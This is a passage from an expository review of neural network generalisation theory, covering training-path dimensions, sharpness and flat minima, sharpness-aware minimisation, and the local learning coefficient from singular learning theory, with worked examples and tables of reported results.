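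In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They apply Andreeva and colleagues' theorem to the gap between a network's denoising loss on new data and its loss on the training data.

### The learning rate as a confounder

Tan and colleagues examined more directly how the learning rate affects the dimension. They repeated the 2023 experiments of Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli, again with a 6×6 grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They trained each network to convergence, then computed both dimensions from a further 5,000 steps. The table gives rank correlations with the generalisation gap. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the runs in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

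| Network and data | Straight-line dimension | Loss-based dimension | Length of final weight vector | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 5 layers, MNIST | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.93 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.97 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 | −0.98 |

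For AlexNet, the straight-line dimension had a correlation of 0.85 with the gap, as the theory suggests, but the loss-based dimension had a correlation of −0.31. Several runs with high learning rates had very high loss-based dimensions and small gaps. Tan and colleagues could not explain why these runs differed from those in the earlier study, although all of them had reached 100% training accuracy. On the image tasks, the learning rate divided by the batch size predicted the gap better than either dimension did. Researchers choose this ratio before training starts, so it isn't a measure of the path, but it could influence both the path's dimension and the gap. The length of the final weight vector had the strongest or joint strongest correlation with the gap in three of the five rows, though the sign of that correlation differed between house prices and images.

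Tan and colleagues controlled for the learning rate by computing partial correlations at each batch size. They predicted the dimension and the gap separately from the learning rate, then correlated what was left over. For the five-layer network on MNIST, the partial correlation between the gap and the straight-line dimension was 0.63 at the smallest batch size but between −0.08 and 0.22 at the other five, none of them statistically significant. For the seven-layer network, the loss-based dimension did better, with significant partial correlations that fell from 0.82 at the smallest batch size to 0.30 at the largest.

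Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure, because the learning rate explained away fewer of its correlations. But on house prices, seven of its eight significant partial correlations were negative, the strongest being −0.82, so a higher dimension usually went with a smaller gap once the learning rate was taken into account. The dimension therefore contains some information beyond the learning rate, but these results contradict the idea that a lower dimension means better generalisation.

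Tan and colleagues also tested whether the dimension and the gap were still related among runs with identical settings. They measured the dependence between the two, then repeatedly shuffled the values among such runs to see how much dependence chance alone would produce. On house-price data, most tests showed a relationship. On MNIST, 20 of the 24 tests gave p-values above 0.05, which they interpret as conditional independence.

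A large p-value doesn't prove independence, however. With about ten runs for each combination of settings, the shuffling test could easily miss a weak relationship. For the seven-layer network on MNIST at batch size 166, it gave a p-value of 0.71 for the loss-based dimension, while the partial correlation was 0.50 and highly significant. Either the shuffling test missed a real relationship, or the partial correlation didn't remove all of the learning rate's influence.

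Tan and colleagues also changed the gap in a way that didn't depend on the learning rate or the batch size. They trained networks on random labels until the networks had memorised them, then trained the same networks on the true labels. Networks that start this way fit the true labels but generalise badly. If the dimension explained the gap, it should have been higher for these networks than for networks with an ordinary random start. It was higher for AlexNet, but for a five-layer network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both dimensions were lower even though the gaps were larger.

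A last experiment varied the width of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. As the network got wider, its test accuracy rose, dipped and then rose again, a pattern known as double descent. The straight-line dimension showed a similar double descent. The generalisation gap changed in only one direction over the same range of widths, and neither dimension followed it.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which set only upper limits. To explain the mismatch, Tan and colleagues suggest that the training runs may not meet the theorems' conditions, or that the mutual information term may be so large that the dimension hardly matters. They could not find a pattern that predicts when the dimension will work as a measure of generalisation.

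### A dimension based on stretching

The newest version, in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need the training path. It starts from the observation that training often seems to be on the verge of instability. In a valley with curvature a, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In practice, the largest curvature often stays around or above 2/η while the training loss continues to fall. The weights may then keep moving around a bounded set, which Tuci and colleagues call an attractor, rather than settle at a single point.

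The sharpness dimension depends on how much a training step stretches or shrinks small distances in different directions. The logarithm of the stretching factor in each direction gives a rate, which is positive for stretching and negative for shrinking. These rates are added from the largest down for as long as the total stays at or above zero. If the rates are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.1, and the third would make the total negative. The dimension is then 2 plus 0.1/0.4, or 2.25.

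Tuci and colleagues prove an upper bound on the generalisation gap that grows with the square root of this dimension. They emphasise that the dimension is smaller than the number of weights at the edge of stability, but that alone doesn't make the bound useful. With 50,000 examples, B = 1 and a resolution δ of 0.001, the term that contains the dimension falls below 1 only if the dimension is below about 450, and even the smallest network in their main experiments had 12,960 weights. Their main theorem also includes a mutual information term, which adds about 0.45 to the bound if the information is 100, although an appendix gives a version based on stability.

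The definition of sharpness dimension also makes it hard to explain why unstable training often generalises better. If every direction shrinks, training settles at a single point and the sharpness dimension is zero. Instability raises the dimension, which loosens this part of the bound.

In the experiments, the older measures did worst on the smallest network, which had three layers and was trained on MNIST. Neither persistent homology dimension captured how the gap varied there, and the lifetime sums correlated only weakly and positively with it. The sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation. But for a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, a persistent homology dimension had the best average granulated coefficient, while an estimate of the sharpness dimension had the best ordinary one. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, estimates of the sharpness dimension correlated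 positively with the gap more consistently than the persistent homology dimension or the lifetime sum did. These comparisons again used grids of learning rates and batch sizes. The learning rate enters the sharpness dimension through the factor 1 − ηa, so it could be a confounder here too.

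## Do flat minima generalise better, and is flatness a real property of the network?

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that a network generalises better if training ends at a flat minimum, a point in a large connected region of weight settings with almost the same loss. This proposal is older than the bounds on training paths and concerns only where the weights end up. It gained support in 2016 from a study of batch size by Keskar and colleagues. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study found large batches gave worse results on new data, and that this drop in performance went with sharper minima.

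Researchers have measured sharpness in several ways. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, discuss these:

- The volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss rises by less than ε. A larger volume means a flatter minimum.
- The curvature of the loss, which comes from the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.
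- The largest rise in loss within a ball of radius ε around the minimum, divided by 1 plus the loss at the minimum. This is close to Keskar's definition.

### Why flatness might help

One argument that flat minima generalise better is that their weights can be written down less precisely. Near a minimum with curvature a, moving a weight by d raises the loss by about ad²/2. If the curvature is 100 times smaller, the weight can be off by ten times as much for the same rise in loss, so it needs one fewer decimal digit. A network that needs few digits has a short description, which suggests that it is simple and less likely to have overfitted. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) notes that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought a short description also requires the minimum to be equally flat for each weight. Later accounts often leave out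 this condition.

PAC-Bayes bounds turn a similar idea into a theorem about random networks. Suppose the weights come from a distribution Q centred on the trained weights w, and P is another distribution, chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

average gap ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/ζ)) / (2n) )

where n is the number of training examples and KL measures how far Q is from P. If both are Gaussian with spread σ in every direction and P is centred at zero, KL equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²). For weights of total length 10 and 50,000 examples, a spread of 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.45, and a spread of 0.1 gives about 0.22. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that a flat minimum allows a larger spread while the average loss stays low. But the bound applies to the randomly perturbed networks rather than to the trained network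 itself, and it depends on the length of the weight vector as well as on flatness.

Andriushchenko and colleagues mention a more visual argument. The loss on new data has a slightly different surface from the training loss. If it is the same surface moved sideways by a distance s, the loss at the trained weights rises by as²/2, where a is the curvature. For s = 0.1, the rise is 0.5 when the curvature is 100 and 0.005 when it is 1. The comparison assumes that the sharp and flat minima shift by the same distance, which is not guaranteed.

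### The same function, fifty times as sharp

Dinh and colleagues' objection is easiest to see in a network with a single ReLU unit. Let w₁ be the weight into the unit and w₂ the weight out of it, and suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1. For positive w₁, the squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)², so every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. The second derivatives there are 2w₂² and 2w₁², and the trace is

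2(w₁² + w₂²)

This is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Yet both networks compute exactly the same function, ReLU(x).

The other two measures don't solve the problem. Within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1), the loss rises to at most about 0.02, but within the same distance from (10, 0.1) it reaches about 1. Volume fails in the opposite way, because it can't distinguish any minimum from any other. The region where the loss is below ε is a strip along the curve, with height 2√ε/w₁ at each w₁. Its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = T is 2√ε log T, which grows without limit, so every minimum on the curve is infinitely flat. (The learning coefficient avoids this by measuring how fast such a volume shrinks near one point.)

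Dinh and colleagues proved that the same happens in larger ReLU networks. Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large, and in deep networks many curvatures can grow at once. They also considered general changes of coordinates, which can change which of two minima is flatter without changing the function either one computes.

Raw sharpness therefore fails the rescaling test, so it can't be what makes a finished network generalise well or badly. It could still correlate with generalisation in practice if ordinary training rarely produces weights as lopsided as (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues accept that minima that generalised well in earlier experiments tended to be flatter.

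Raw sharpness does affect training. Gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only where the largest curvature is below 2/η. When η is 0.1, this limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). Huang and Deng also describe how the noise from random batches is stronger in sharper directions and tends to push the weights out of sharp minima. These effects explain well why training ends at flat minima, but not why such minima should generalise. Some theorems are meant to fill this gap. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that in specific examples, all the flat minima have small weights, and small weights can limit how complicated a function is.

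### Measures that survive rescaling

Researchers have responded by designing measures of flatness that change only when the function changes. These measures are easier to compare in an example with two units. Let q₁ and q₂ be the weights into the units and k₁ and k₂ the weights out of them, with loss (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ − 1)². Transformers also compute a product of this form, without a ReLU in between, when they multiply "queries" by "keys" to determine how strongly one part of the input influences another.

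Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows each weight to move in proportion to its size. In the version Andriushchenko and colleagues use, it is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all changes δ for which the vector of ratios δᵢ/|wᵢ| has Euclidean norm at most ρ. Another version averages this difference over random changes. For small ρ at a minimum, the average is proportional to the sum over all weights of wᵢ² times the curvature for weight i. In the one-unit network, this sum is 4 at every minimum.

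Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in the same year, looks at one layer. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compute it for the last layer as

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ × trace(H_s,s′)

where w_s contains the weights into output s, H_s,s′ is the part of the Hessian that involves outputs s and s′, and the sum covers every pair of outputs. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. With one output, κ is the squared length of the last layer's weights times the trace of that layer's Hessian. The table gives each measure for four weight settings, all with q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ = 1.

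| Weights | Hessian trace | Adaptive sharpness (sum above) | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| q and k both (0.71, 0.71) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both q's multiplied by 10, both k's divided by 10 | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Only q₁ multiplied by 10 and k₁ divided by 10 | 102 | 2 | 51 |
| q and k both rotated to (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Adaptive sharpness is invariant under any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the function. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this covers the main rescalings in modern networks, including those between ReLU layers, those around normalisation layers, and multiplying all queries by a number while dividing all keys by it. But adaptive sharpness changes under rotation. This doesn't matter for ReLU units, because rotating their weights generally changes the function. But rotating queries and keys together preserves a transformer's function, as does, more generally,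 applying any invertible matrix to the queries and the matching inverse to the keys. Relative flatness is invariant under rotations and under Dinh and colleagues' rescaling of whole layers, but not under rescaling a single unit.

Geodesic sharpness, proposed in 2025, accounts for the larger symmetries of transformers. It treats all weight settings connected by such a symmetry as a single point, then measures changes along the shortest paths, or geodesics, in the resulting curved space. If q and k in the table were queries and keys, it would by construction give all four rows the same value. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead replaces ordinary distance with one based on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a change in the weights alters the predictions. However, simply dividing the Hessian by the Fisher matrix would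 leave little to distinguish one minimum from another when a network fits every target exactly and the loss is squared error, because the two matrices are then proportional.

Adaptive sharpness also depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a network gets every training example right, multiplying its outputs by a large number lowers both the usual classification loss and the sharpness towards zero without changing the predicted classes. To remove this effect, Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sharpness after normalising each set of outputs to a standard spread.

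Even a measure with the right invariances has to summarise many directions in one number. Andriushchenko and colleagues show why the choice of summary matters, using a linear predictor with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where u and v are the weights. On suitably standardised data, one form of average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, while the matching worst-case form equals the largest |βᵢ|. For coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both are 1. For (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the average form is 1.6 and the worst-case form is 0.4, so the two measures rank the predictors' flatness in opposite orders. The average form is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case form is better if many inputs matter equally. Both depend only on the function, so invariance is no basis for choosing between them.

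*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) also shows that flatness depends on direction. When small networks were trained on regression tasks, many runs ended in long channels where the loss fell extremely slowly while the outgoing weights of two or more units grew without limit. These channels can look like ordinary flat minima, but they were flatter in their flattest direction and sharper in their sharpest direction than minima at finite weights.

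### What the large comparisons found

The strongest early evidence for flatness came from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, optimiser, depth and width. They stopped training each network when its loss reached a fixed threshold, so that differences in fit would not distort the comparison. They then tested how well 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap. Measures based on sharpness, including some from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some correlated negatively with the gap.

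Jiang and colleagues introduced the granulated version of Kendall's coefficient because an ordinary correlation can be misleading. They calculated that a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would have an ordinary coefficient of 0.362 but a granulated one of 0.11. They call their method only a small step towards finding causes.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected to the averaging. If a measure is right about 90 kinds of change and always wrong about another ten, its average is high, but a theory built on it is false for those ten. The paper compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments that varied width, depth, learning rate and the amount of training data. It calculated how often each measure correctly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink for each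 kind of change, and judged the measure by its worst result. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one kind of change.

Most measures performed well when the amount of training data changed. None was reliable when width or depth changed, although some PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large share of those cases. Measures based on the size of the weights did best when the learning rate changed. The test is strict, because a property that affects generalisation could still fail it if some change to the network also altered a second, stronger influence. But it does rule out the claim that flatness alone explains differences in generalisation.

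Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples, since the arguments for flatness concern minima on the same loss surface. In the table, a positive correlation means flatter networks made fewer errors.

| Networks | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | near zero or negative |
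| 72 versions of CLIP, an image–text model, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | randomly chosen training settings | no useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered kinds of image such as sketches |
| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | random seed only | at most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | learning rate, augmentation, mixing of images, sharpness-aware training | 0.30 and −0.36 for two versions of the measure |
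| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | as for ResNet-18 | −0.68 without normalised outputs |

The ImageNet networks had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there was plenty of variation to predict. For CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each kind and kept only those with at most 1% training error, so that sharpness would reflect curvature near a minimum. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks generalised clearly better, but this relation did not hold when networks with different settings were compared.

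Much of the pattern seems to come from the learning rate. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, for the ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and for CLIP. When a network starts from random weights, a higher learning rate often helps it generalise too, so flatness goes with good results. Fine-tuning CLIP with a higher learning rate changes features that it learned from a much larger data set, and accuracy on sketches and similar images falls, so there flatness goes with bad results.

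The BERT experiment used the same learning rate for every network, so learning rate can't be a confounder. Accuracy on one set of unusual sentences ranged from 5% to 55% but was almost unrelated to sharpness. However, rotating the queries and keys of a transformer like BERT can change its adaptive sharpness without changing the function it computes. The weak correlations for transformers may therefore partly reflect a flawed measure, but this flaw can't explain the results for the ResNets, which have no queries or keys.

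Sharpness can also vary when the generalisation gap doesn't. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate an inner circle of points from an outer one. As the circles moved closer together, the minima became sharper as measured by relative flatness, even though every network classified all the test points correctly. Training on random labels made the minima much sharper still, and those networks generalised badly. A sharp minimum may therefore mean that a network has memorised its data, or only that the classes are close together.

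### Sharpness-aware minimisation as an experiment

Correlations leave open whether making a network flatter would improve it. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks like a way to find out. Instead of lowering the loss at the current weights, it lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max of L(w + δ), for ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

In practice, each update in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a step of length ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM often improves test accuracy, which many researchers have taken as evidence that flatness helps generalisation.

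Mason-Williams and colleagues tested whether SAM produces flatter networks. They trained ten networks under each condition, reusing the same ten sets of initial weights and the same order of training examples. The table gives averages for ResNet-18. The Fisher–Rao norm, another sharpness measure, reflects how strongly the loss on the training examples responds when all the weights grow by the same factor.

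| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | SAM | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 53.0% | 32 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAM | 55.6% | 124 | 0.40 |
| TinyImageNet | Plain | 50.3% | – | 0.48 |
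| TinyImageNet | SAM | 53.7% | – | 0.43 |

SAM raised accuracy on both CIFAR data sets and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It made the networks sharper by both measures on the CIFAR data sets, but slightly flatter on TinyImageNet, where relative flatness needed too much memory to compute. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that some tasks need a complex function.

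Differences in the networks' confidence could explain part of this result more simply. For a two-class network that gives the correct answer a probability p, the curvature of the usual loss with respect to the output is p(1 − p). This is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so a fairly small drop in confidence makes the curvature nine times as large. The plain CIFAR-10 networks got essentially all the training images right, while those with augmentation and SAM got about 97.7% right. SAM and augmentation may have made the networks look sharper by leaving them less certain about their training images. Starting from the same weights doesn't control for this. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with training loss held equal, a control that Jiang and colleagues used.

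An experiment on grokking, or delayed generalisation, also supports a role for flatness in generalisation. Han and colleagues (2025), as cited by Mason-Williams and colleagues, found that preventing relative flatness from improving during training made it harder for networks to move beyond memorising. This comes closer to intervening on an invariant measure, although whatever keeps a network sharp may also interfere with learning in other ways.

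The most direct challenge to the causal reading of SAM comes from a 2023 study of simple networks by Wen and colleagues. According to *Strong convexity-guided hyper-parameter optimization for flatter losses* (2024), the study found that low sharpness is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, and that the relationship depends on the data and the architecture. On one task, exclusive-or, where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, adding a constant term to a two-layer network was enough to break the link between flatness and generalisation. This can happen because sharpness is measured only on the training examples. Two networks can give the same outputs on every training example, even when their weights are changed slightly in the same way, but give different outputs on other inputs.

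Wen and colleagues also found settings in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet SAM still finds ones that generalise well. If the good and bad solutions are equally flat, SAM must favour the good ones for some reason other than flatness, perhaps the route it takes through weight space. Better accuracy after SAM is therefore weak evidence that flatness caused the improvement. Flatness might still contribute in architectures where all the flattest solutions generalise. One test would be to compare networks trained with SAM to equally flat networks trained with another method, at the same training loss. If the SAM networks still generalised better, something other than flatness must explain at least part of their advantage.

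## Does the volume of good solutions explain which one training finds?

In the one-unit network of Dinh and colleagues, every minimum along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 had infinite volume, so the minima could not be distinguished by volume. Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, uses a rate instead. In a small region around one minimum, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest occupy some volume, and the rate is how fast that volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. Where it shrinks slowly, many settings have nearly the lowest loss, and a learner that weighs up all possible settings will favour that region.

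Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the loss rises in every direction from the best setting. The number of weights, d, is then a reasonable measure of complexity. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these conditions. In the one-unit network, only the product w₁w₂ affects the loss near the curve, so counting both weights overstates the network's complexity.

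### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt Watanabe's definition to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. As ε approaches zero,

volume ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A smaller λ means more volume remains as the tolerance tightens. The table shows four simple cases.

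| Excess loss | Where it is below ε | Size of that region | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w between −√ε and √ε | 2√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | w between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of radius √ε | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂², both weights between −1 and 1 | a cross along the two axes | 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

In the last case the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form two crossing lines. The logarithm comes from the arms of the cross, which get thinner away from the centre. At ε = 0.0001, the cross has an area of about 0.22 and the disc about 0.0003, so the cross is more than 700 times larger even though both models have two weights.

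*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives rules for such cases. If the loss is a sum of parts with separate weights, their λs add, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for the disc. If it is a product of such parts, λ is the smallest of their λs, which gives 1/2 for the cross. For a harder loss, a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)…, up to a positive factor. If the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…, then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k). For the disc, substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies areas by u, so k = 1 and h = 1, which again gives λ = 1.

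In a regular model λ = d/2, so one can think of 2λ as an effective number of weights. The one-unit network has λ = 1/2 everywhere on its curve, or one effective weight.

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies volumes by factors between two positive limits, which affects c but not the exponent. The minima at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), whose Hessian traces were 4 and 200, therefore have the same λ. Because of this invariance, λ doesn't measure ordinary curvature. The losses w² and 100w² both have λ = 1/2, and any two minima of a regular model have the same λ.

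Despite its origin in algebraic geometry, λ is not a topological property. Substituting w = u³ is a continuous deformation of the line, but it turns w² into u⁶. Measured by length in u, λ is 1/6 instead of 1/2. (The inverse, a cube root, isn't smooth at zero.)

### A trade-off between fit and volume

Watanabe's main theorems are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for every weight setting. After n examples, it multiplies the prior at each setting by e^(−n × training loss) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. It predicts by averaging over the posterior rather than using a single network.

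Around a minimum with training loss L, the settings that keep most of their probability are those with excess loss below about 1/n. Their volume is about n^(−λ), so the region's total weight before rescaling is about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The free energy is minus the logarithm of this weight:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

A lower F means a more probable region. The full formula also contains −(m − 1) log log n and a term that stays bounded as n grows. The table compares a simple solution with one that fits better but has a higher λ.

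| Examples | F of simple solution (L = 0.5, λ = 2) | F of better-fitting solution (L = 0.4, λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2 | 86.1 |
| 400 | 212.0 | 219.9 |
| 600 | 312.8 | 304.0 |
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 469.1 |

The two solutions are equally probable at about 497 examples. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on F. At 400 examples the odds are about 2,800 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 600 they are about 6,800 to 1 against it. When two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable once there are enough examples. With fewer examples, the bounded term can outweigh the difference in λ. *Patterning* (2026) accordingly describes λ as determining which of several equally good algorithms the posterior favours.

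The same formula gives the expected error, because the average loss on the next example equals the growth in average free energy from n examples to n + 1. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n, the Bayesian prediction is on average λ/n worse than the best the model could do. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, with 1,649,402 weights and 50,000 images, treating the model as regular would give an excess loss of 16.5, far more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing at random among ten classes. Nobody knows the true value of λ for this network, but an excess of 0.1 would require it to be about 5,000, the same as for a regular model with 10,000 weights.

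This excess loss differs from the generalisation gap, which is the average difference between the Bayesian learner's loss on new data and on training data. Watanabe shows that the gap is 2ν/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, is a separate quantity from λ. So even within the theory, λ doesn't determine the gap by itself.

### Estimating λ in a real network

Researchers know exact values of λ for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) supplies bounds at singular points because an earlier formula, valid only at nonsingular points, sometimes gave values far from the known ones. For larger networks, researchers estimate λ by disturbing the trained weights w* and measuring how much the loss rises:

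estimated λ = nβ × (average training loss near w* − training loss at w*)

with β = 1/log n. This choice of β comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). The average is over weights w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × training loss − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where γ keeps them close to w*. Without γ, the average of w² for a loss of w² is 1/(2nβ), so the formula correctly gives 1/2. For w⁴ it gives 1/4.

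Lau and colleagues draw these weights using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise. They tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose λ is known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights.

But the term with γ can distort the estimate. For a loss of aw², the estimate becomes (1/2) / (1 + γ/(2nβa)). With 50,000 examples and γ = 100, this is 0.49 when a = 1 but only 0.04 when a = 0.001, although the true λ is 1/2 in both cases. So the estimate partly measures ordinary flatness, and rescaling the weights could in principle change it, though an experiment by Lau and colleagues supports invariance under rescaling in practice. Treating a nearly flat direction as flat may make sense when data are limited, but the result is then no longer the λ in the theorems.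 The estimate also depends on the quality of the sampling, and *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a benchmark for it.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, changing one training setting at a time. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, even when the training loss had fallen to zero. But each setting could have affected λ and accuracy separately, just as the learning rate could confound the results for path dimensions and sharpness. The true λ of these networks is also unknown, so the estimates are only meaningful relative to one another.

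### Stages of training and compression

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ during training. One of their two transformers was a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided its training into five stages at the points where the estimated λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

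- Up to step 900, it learned which word fragment tends to follow which.
- Up to step 6,500, it learned common longer sequences and began to use position.
- Up to step 8,500, some attention heads began to look at the previous fragment.
- Up to step 17,000, other heads learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and copy what came next.
- In the last stage, they found no significant change.

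The other transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. At first it did not use the examples, then it learned to use them, and later it got worse on unusually large inputs. Its training also had five stages, and again the last had no matching change. Standard measures based on the Hessian did not clearly show the boundaries between its stages.

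λ picked out these stages without anyone having to know what the networks were learning, which is a real advantage. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes after fixing the boundaries, and a training run contains many changes to find. They leave open whether changes in λ cause changes in structure. They also applied the estimator in the middle of training, when the weights are not at a minimum and λ is, strictly speaking, undefined.

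The estimated λ fell during the language model's third stage and the other network's third and fourth stages. In the usual picture of Bayesian learning, as in the table above, more data lead to a better fit and a *higher* λ. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that these stages still lack a full theoretical account.

The link with compression is more direct. Each time the tolerance ε halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify a good enough weight setting. This corrects Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument that flat minima have short descriptions, which used the volume formula for ordinary bowls. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) includes a proof that singular models have a code whose extra length depends on λ. In experiments on Pythia, a family of language models, the estimated λ was closely related to how far the models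 could be compressed, for example by storing weights with fewer digits. This is good evidence that the estimate measures something real about trained networks. A compressible network could still generalise badly, though, if its short description is of the wrong function.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The λ/n theorem is about an average over a whole posterior, whereas training produces a single network. Watanabe points out that in singular models, the single best-fitting weight setting gives a higher loss on new data than Bayesian averaging does. Training also moves step by step from a starting point, so it may never reach the region that the posterior favours.

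Several researchers have tried to narrow this gap. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material. They argue that, with reasonable settings, the weights end up distributed locally like a posterior modified to account for which regions training can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added noise, near the weights where the loss is lowest. The noise pulls the weights towards more singular regions, and the pull grows without limit as the weights approach them.

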